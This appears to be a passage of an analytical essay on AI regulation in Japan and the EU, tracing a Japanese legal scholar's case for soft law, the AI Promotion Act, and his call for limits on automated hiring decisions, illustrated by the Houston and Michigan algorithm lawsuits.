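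The comparison shows that experts can write rules that much of the public disagrees with. It does little to support the case against hard law, since the German rules of 2017 were official guidelines rather than hard law. It also doesn't show a gap between German and Japanese values. In the survey, the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries that included Japan, so a ban on distinctions by age might cause less trouble there than elsewhere.

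Other speakers at the 2022 forum were less keen for Japan to distance itself from Europe. Arisa Ema agreed that attitudes to privacy, dignity and work vary between countries, but wanted Japan to seek ways to cooperate with the EU. Takeshi Fukuda of IBM Japan pointed out that an AI system may move between countries and have to meet the strictest of their rules. A Japanese exporter could therefore have to follow European law, whatever values Japan prefers.

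### Strict liability for high-risk AI

In his 2021 talk, Hirano examined another European plan. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable for harm. Operators of other AI would be liable unless they proved they were not at fault. The law would also cap compensation and void contracts that excluded liability.

The Parliament's reasons overlapped with Hirano's worries. Victims struggle to prove a case against an AI system that is opaque, autonomous, dependent on data and updated after sale. Hirano nevertheless thought the plan harsher than product liability, because a victim would not have to show a defect. He compared it with the American rule on abnormally dangerous activities, such as demolition with dynamite, an example from his book on torts. That rule covers activities that are not in common use and remain highly risky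 even if everyone takes reasonable care. The comparison therefore becomes less apt as AI spreads.

He then asked whether the law would discourage development, whether industry agreed with it, and whether the various European interests had reached a consensus, since about a dozen countries seemed to disagree. He also asked whether a public compensation scheme like New Zealand's, which pays accident victims without a lawsuit, would cost less to run. He objected, too, that the Parliament's report rested on hypotheses instead of real AI cases.

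That last objection is consistent with Hirano's earlier argument that guidelines should cover general AI while it was still hypothetical, provided that a hypothesis can justify a recommendation but not a penalty. This seems to be his view. He did not reject strict liability altogether, and in the same talk he called it desirable where only one side can prevent the harm.

### The European case for binding rules

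In 2022, Hirano concluded that soft law "might be more appropriate" for current AI systems, though it was not enforceable, and that the European proposals were worth studying. On the panel that day, he said that he understood the wish to be on the safe side but saw a risk of delaying innovation. He preferred to ask which regulations were reasonable for particular risks rather than choose between soft and hard law.

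The European case for binding law begins with soft law's lack of enforceability. Under soft law, a company decides whether to respect the people its system affects, and the companies with the most to gain from ignoring a guideline are the least likely to follow it. A firm that spends money on safeguards can also lose business to one that doesn't, whereas a binding rule puts the same cost on both.

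Kento Yamamoto (2023), in *EU の AI 規則案とデジタル立憲主義*, connects the EU's proposal with digital constitutionalism, the idea that constitutional values should govern the digital world. A central claim is that private companies can hold state-like power there and so need constitutional limits. The owner of an AI system that can decide who gets a loan or a public benefit has some of the power over people's lives that the police have, and few people would accept voluntary guidelines as the only restraint on the police.

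The risks also extend beyond accidents. Kazuki Kita's *EUが目指すAI社会のための規制法* lists dangers to fundamental rights, popular sovereignty and democracy alongside unsafe cars and drones. A later lawsuit is a poor remedy for many of these harms. Someone rejected by an algorithm may never learn that it made the decision, and a court cannot rerun an election. If lawmakers wait for proven harm before regulating, some people will already have been hurt.

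This case does not depend on fear or on misjudging probability. Yamamoto finds that members of the European Commission's expert advisory group widely shared the constitutional ideas. Someone who holds that people have a right to an explanation of decisions about them will not give it up just because explanations cost more than the average error. Hirano's cost-benefit test can help in choosing between ways to protect such a right, but it cannot settle whether the right should exist.

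### What became of the EU's plans

The EU adopted the AI Act on 21 May 2024, and it entered into force that August. According to CRIC, a Japanese copyright information centre, the Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes and applies directly in every member state. CRIC also notes a chapter on supporting innovation by start-ups and smaller firms. Tonomura and colleagues give the maximum fine as 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

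The bans began to apply in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. Most duties for high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to delay them by up to 16 months. ARC WATCHING's *AI活用と規制の綱引き* (2026), a Japanese business research report, describes this as a concession to the American government and to large European and American technology companies, which complained that strict rules obstruct innovation. *AI 規正論 2.0*, a paper on certifying AI systems, also gives practical reasons for the delay, including late technical standards and certification bodies that were not ready.

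The delay became law days before the deadline. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. It also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps.

These events partly support Hirano's view. The EU passed a detailed law before it had the means to apply it, then had to change the timetable. The late standards also show a drawback of Kudo's solution, since postponing the detail can leave companies without usable rules. But they are not evidence that the Act deterred valuable innovation. The high-risk duties have yet to apply, so nobody can measure their full effect. The EU kept its bans and added one, which suggests that it still accepts early restriction in principle. It also showed that legislators can revise a binding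 law within two years, so such laws can be less rigid than they are said to be.

Hirano's doubts about the liability plan have held up better. Hirano asked in 2021 whether Europeans had reached a consensus, and they had not. The Commission never proposed the strict liability regime that the Parliament wanted. Its milder draft AI Liability Directive of 2022 kept liability based on fault but made fault easier to prove. The Commission dropped that draft in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

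The EU did make binding law on the underlying problem through a different law, the new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. It treats software as a product and helps victims who cannot prove a defect because the technology is too complex, though liability still requires a defect. It gave member states until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws. The directive is closer to the field in which Hirano began.

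### The scheme in 2026

Hirano restated the comparison in his August 2026 interview with Science Portal. He still associated the EU with the precautionary principle and the United States with permissionless innovation. He thought the American trend had intensified since President Trump's return, but he now added that states make their own laws and that some, such as Illinois, already regulate certain uses of AI. He also said a change of leadership could alter federal policy, and he advised against looking only at Washington.

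The qualification matters because a company that hires staff in Illinois must obey the state's law whatever the federal government prefers. ARC WATCHING reports that the Trump administration was concerned about the states' separate rules. So "permissionless" fits one side of an American dispute better than the country as a whole. Hirano's view of Europe has also become more complicated, since in his talk *AI法案とAI制度研究会* (2025) he cites EU limits on AI at work with approval.

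Other Japanese writers had already found that the three positions overlapped. Sanbe argued in 2023 that the AI bills of the EU, the United States and Canada resembled one another, and asked whether Japan would take a different path from the other major democracies. He also observed that some Japanese had urged the EU to adopt soft law but had not urged the United States to do the same. In 2024, Tonomura and colleagues described the EU, the United States and China as all moving towards legal regulation of the most advanced models. Hirano's scheme does not include China, which combines strong state control with the promotion of AI.

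The American part of this convergence did not last. It relied heavily on an October 2023 presidential order that bound federal agencies rather than companies, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Soft law is not unique to Japan. The Mercatus Center, an American research institute, presents it as a way to reconcile permissionless innovation with demands for more responsible development.

The contrast Hirano drew and the convergence his critics described were both accurate for a time. Tagui Ichikawa (2023), in *世界の人工知能（AI）ガバナンス制度の進化メカニズム*, offers a better model for such changes, in which technology and institutions evolve together and differences between regions produce new kinds of regulation. Hirano seems aware that his comparison applies only to a limited period, since the caption on the chart he supplied for the 2026 interview restricts it to the time before enforcement of the EU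 AI Act.

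## Japan's AI law and Hirano's case for limits on AI decisions, 2024–2026

Hirano argued in 2017 that guidelines would help calm people's fears of AI. By 2024 Japan had several sets of guidelines, but most people still wanted more law. The interim report behind Japan's AI law, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), cites a KPMG study of 17 countries in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country. In the same study, 77% thought AI needed regulation, which put Japan near the middle. In a separate survey of 4,000 people in Japan, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against misuse of AI and crimes committed with it.

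These figures suggest distrust of existing law more than an unusual desire for regulation. They also don't show what sort of law people wanted, such as one that punishes fraudsters or one that imposes duties on developers. Ryo Ogawa of the University of Tokyo interviewed companies and surveyed citizens for *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望* (2024) and found that both groups widely accepted stricter rules for greater risks.

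According to Fukuoka's *AI新法を読み解く* (2025), a lawyer's commentary on the bill, the government also wanted to promote AI because Japan had fallen behind in developing and using it. In Japan, 9.1% of individuals used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China, according to a white paper cited in the interim report.

### The study group

The government set up the AI Institutional Study Group in July 2024 to consider whether Japan needed legislation. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired the group, whose 14 members included Hirano, Fukuoka, several people from industry and a consumer adviser. At the first meeting, on 2 August, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked them to balance innovation against risk. He also wanted flexible rules compatible with those of other countries, and proper use of AI by the government.

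The companies that appeared before the group disagreed about how much law Japan needed. According to the minutes of 12 September, *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), Microsoft's delegate proposed requiring developers of very risky models to notify the government, and requiring a licence for the infrastructure those models run on. NTT's delegate preferred to start with guidelines, collect cases of actual harm, and write hard law where those cases showed a need. One group member said that soft law alone lacked force, and another said that collecting cases was the hardest part.

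The group's conclusions were closer to NTT's position. Its members accepted that penalties make a rule effective, but thought legislators need time to define exactly what they forbid. They also feared that Japanese companies, which they considered careful about compliance, would respond to a new regulation by holding back more than it required. They therefore wanted to regulate only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily. They argued that a statute without penalties could still have some effect because it would put companies' responsibilities into law.

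Jiji Press (2024) reported that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba ordered a bill when the group presented its draft on 26 December 2024. A four-week consultation drew 4,557 comments, 4,217 of them from individuals, but the changes that followed did not alter the draft's substance. Nobody objected to the report at the final meeting on 4 February 2025. One member said that the state's duty to protect people's lives, property and rights can outweigh short-term innovation, according to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), which do not name the speaker.

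The American think tank CSIS saw the outcome as a retreat, and its *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* described Japan as "hitting the brakes on the race to regulate AI". The Japanese report nevertheless led to the country's first general law on AI.

### What the AI Promotion Act requires

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. In March, while the bill was still before the Diet, Hirano had gone through it in a talk at a university conference. He drew attention to these articles:

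- Article 13 obliges the state to draw up guidelines in line with international norms.
- Article 16 has the state gather information about AI and analyse cases in which its use "for improper purposes or by inappropriate methods" has harmed people's rights. The state then gives guidance and advice to businesses and others.
- Article 7 tells businesses to try to make active use of AI and to cooperate with the government's measures.

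The Act also required a national AI plan and created an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including all cabinet ministers.

Article 13 gives a statutory basis to the kind of guidelines that Hirano had helped to write since 2016. Article 7 says that businesses "must cooperate", but the government told the Diet that this was an unenforceable duty to make best efforts, as Hirano explained to Science Portal. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) notes that a business that fails to cooperate may receive guidance or recommendations. Officials have also discussed publishing the names of such businesses, but the Act contains no procedure for this. Inoue and Kamata (2025), in *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*, add that the Act creates no enforceable rights, so it gives people harmed by an AI system no new legal claim.

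### Why Hirano calls it semi-hard law

Hirano calls the Act "semi-hard law" because it lies between guidelines and legislation backed by sanctions. His reasons for leaving out sanctions are that strict rules could discourage the development and use of AI, and that many of its risks are speculative or have not fully materialised. Legislators need facts to justify a penalty, and he thinks it is difficult in practice to specify when to punish a problem that has not yet occurred.

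He therefore wants the authorities to enforce existing law first. If they apply it properly and some harms still go unremedied, those cases will reveal the gaps and supply the facts for new legislation. He expects that legislation to amend the statutes that govern particular industries.

A case from the job market shows that this can work. In 2019 the recruitment site Rikunabi turned out to have sold employers predictions of how likely individual students were to turn down job offers. The privacy regulator acted under existing law, and in 2020 the Diet amended that law to cover a kind of data transfer the case had exposed.

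But the method depends on active regulators. Inoue and Kamata report that the same regulator warned OpenAI in June 2023 about transparency and safeguards, but by July 2025 had issued no further public warnings about generative AI and taken no specific enforcement action. If regulators rarely act, a lack of known gaps is weak evidence that the law is adequate.

The study group's report has a table that matches the risks of AI with existing laws, such as vehicle safety law for self-driving cars and criminal law for deepfakes. The table lists no law for the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence.

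Hirano says the government can use its investigative power to follow research and prepare for AI that surpasses humans. But this power does not let the government stop anything. Hirano warns developers not to leave the safety of general AI until late, and that warning applies to legislators too.

### The precedent in employment law

Hirano cites the Equal Employment Opportunity Act as a precedent, saying it was not a regulatory law at first but became one as society changed. Under the version the Diet passed in 1985, employers only had to try to treat women equally in recruitment, hiring and promotion, though the Act banned discrimination in dismissal and retirement. A 1997 amendment also banned discrimination in recruitment, hiring and promotion, and allowed the labour ministry to publish the names of employers that ignored its recommendations.

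The example shows that a Japanese statute can begin with requests and become binding later. This can take a long time, as the ban on discrimination in hiring applied only from April 1999. A delay that long would matter more for AI, which has changed greatly in a few years.

The precedent fits Hirano's argument about missing facts less well. Discrimination against women was already well established in 1985. In 1981, Japan's Supreme Court had struck down a Nissan rule that made women retire at a younger age than men. Legislators had the facts and still chose a weak law, so facts alone may not be enough to get the AI Promotion Act strengthened.

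### Objections and the first year

Critics in the Diet said that duties of effort and cooperation were not enough. Hirano replies by repeating his reasons for enforcing current law first. He adds that the new headquarters can support a ministry when AI seems to be breaking a law in that ministry's field.

Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, defends the approach for different reasons. She argues that Japanese companies tend to follow guidelines because they fear for their reputations, want to keep the government's support and expect stricter rules if they don't comply. The government also invites leading companies to help write the guidelines, which implicitly commits them to the result. She concedes that the model depends on trust, and that the government may need stronger measures if it fails.

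These incentives are plausible for a large company with a reputation to protect, but weaker for a small, little-known vendor. Joel Naoki Christoph, an economist who works on AI governance, also considers the Japanese approach coherent but, in *Regulating artificial intelligence*, names enforceability and the protection of fundamental rights as its weak points.

The Act took full effect on 1 September 2025, and the Cabinet approved the first national plan that December. Some in the governing camp already want to go further. According to the Liberal Democratic Party's 2026 *AI White Paper 2.0*, Japan can no longer simply extend its past strategy because AI agents have arrived. There is little evidence that the Act has improved enforcement. In August 2026, Hirano still described what the headquarters "may" do and gave no example of it acting.

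### Machines that choose people

Hirano is much less patient with automated decision-making, which leaves decisions about people wholly or largely to software. Some students from his first seminar at Chuo's new faculty told him that they had failed AI interviews while looking for work. When he asked why, they said they didn't know or that nothing could be done. It troubled him that they did not question a machine's power over something so important.

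Hirano objects that hiring software is inaccurate, opaque and unaccountable. In the 2025 talk he gave the example of a system that linked success at work to being called Jared and having played lacrosse at school. Such a pattern may exist in the data without either trait causing success. A program set to reject applicants with career gaps of more than six months may exclude a capable woman who took leave to have a child. Because employers don't follow the careers of the people they reject, nobody can check whether the software was right about them. In Science Portal's *The AI Act [Part 2]* (2026), Hirano said that such predictions may be closer to fortune-telling than science.

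Employers don't track the people rejected by human interviewers either, and interviewers have their own prejudices. Some researchers argue that people irrationally prefer human judgment even when an algorithm is more accurate, a bias known as algorithm aversion. Hirano devoted much of a 2024 article, *AIに不適合なアルゴリズム回避論*, to disputing this. He warns of the opposite error, automation bias, in which people trust a machine too much. In his 2025 slides, he adds that software cannot read context, use unrecorded information or exercise discretion.

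This is a good reason not to leave the final choice to a program, but it doesn't prove that human recruiters choose better. Secrecy and scale are stronger grounds for special rules. An applicant can at least ask an interviewer for reasons, and a bad interviewer affects hiring at one employer, whereas a vendor can sell the same faulty program to hundreds.

In a memorandum in *AI制度研究会 構成員提出資料* (2024), a set of papers from the study group's members, Hirano proposed that the authorities check whether hiring software complies with the ban on indirect discrimination added to the Equal Employment Opportunity Act in 2006. He also suggested considering limits in education and at work on software intended to read emotions from faces. In support, he cited the EU AI Act, which bans most such systems in workplaces and schools, and laws on hiring technology in Illinois, Maryland and New York City.

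He doubted two common safeguards, asking applicants for consent and having a person approve the machine's decision, because they may only make a bad system look respectable. An auditor who is not independent of the company may give "false assurance". Hirano compared this to the Takarazuka Revue, a Japanese theatre company whose internal inquiry into bullying he considered untrustworthy. Ideally, he wanted outside researchers to test the software, but he left open what compromise would be acceptable.

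Hirano makes no exception for start-ups. He told Science Portal that "regulation is entirely appropriate" if a company of any size cannot offer an acceptable service where jobs or rights are at stake. A small family restaurant is as liable for food poisoning as a large manufacturer, because the victim is equally ill. The study group had emphasized instead that general rules should be manageable for businesses of every size, including start-ups.

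### Houston and Michigan

Hirano supports his case with two American lawsuits. In Houston, the school district used a program called EVAAS to score teachers and dismissed some of the lowest scorers. The vendor, SAS, kept the source code secret even from the district, so nobody could reproduce a score or check it for errors. The teachers and their union sued. According to Hirano, the court ruled that the district could no longer use the algorithm.

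The court did not go that far. In May 2017 it denied the district summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on the claim that teachers had no fair chance to challenge their scores. It sided with the district on the teachers' other constitutional claims. The two sides settled that October, before any trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The result was close to the one Hirano describes, but because it came from an agreement, it set no precedent. His slides link to a news report of the settlement.

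Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud by benefit claimants. Hirano's slides report that 93% of its automated findings of fraud were false positives. The study group's report gives the same error rate for two years from 2013 and says that the system wrongly accused 20,000 people.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, the 2019 appeal ruling that Hirano cites, the court held only that the claimants' allegations, if true, were enough for their suit against agency officials to continue. It did not decide whether the allegations were true. Hirano's slide describes the ruling correctly.

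Both cases are good evidence that secret or careless automation can do serious damage. They are weaker legal models for hiring, because the US constitutional right to a fair procedure binds public bodies, not private employers. They are more relevant to the Japanese government's plans to use AI. The study group mentioned both when it advised officials to be cautious about automatically adopting an AI system's output where people's rights are at stake.

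### Mechanical decisions and value judgments

Hirano would let machines make what he calls mechanical decisions, such as sorting cucumbers by shape or calling a tennis ball in or out. He is cautious about letting them make value judgments, such as hiring and promotion decisions. His example is the baseball player Shohei Ohtani, whose extraordinary statistics do not capture his influence on his teammates.

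The distinction resembles the one lawyers draw between rules and standards. A speed limit of 60 km/h is a rule that a machine can apply, while a duty to drive safely is a standard that calls for judgment. But people sometimes want judgment even where there is a rule. A machine would penalise a pitcher for exceeding the time limit, but in the 2025 talk Hirano described an umpire who did not do so just after Ohtani had reached a historic record.

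Michigan's system shows a more serious difficulty. Comparing two records of a person's income looks mechanical, but deciding that a mismatch is fraud requires a judgment about intent. An agency could describe the whole process as mechanical and automate it. The line between mechanical tasks and judgment would work better if regulators also considered how much a mistake could harm the person. Hirano comes close to this when he says AI should not be used lightly in decisions that affect people's lives or rights.

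Hirano's wish for firmer limits here is compatible with his preference for soft law. He objects to penalties for harms that are still speculative, but he thinks American experience has already shown the harm hiring software can do. His test for strict liability also supports firmer limits, since an applicant cannot prevent a defect in an employer's software.

How Japan would get from the AI Promotion Act to those limits is less clear. Hirano expects harms to come to light and give legislators their facts, but rejected job applicants seldom learn why they failed, and his own students did not ask. The study group listed the screening of job seekers among its concerns and told the government to find out what was happening. Article 16 allows officials to investigate, but they cannot force a vendor to open its software to inspection. In Houston, even the customer could not inspect the vendor's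 software.
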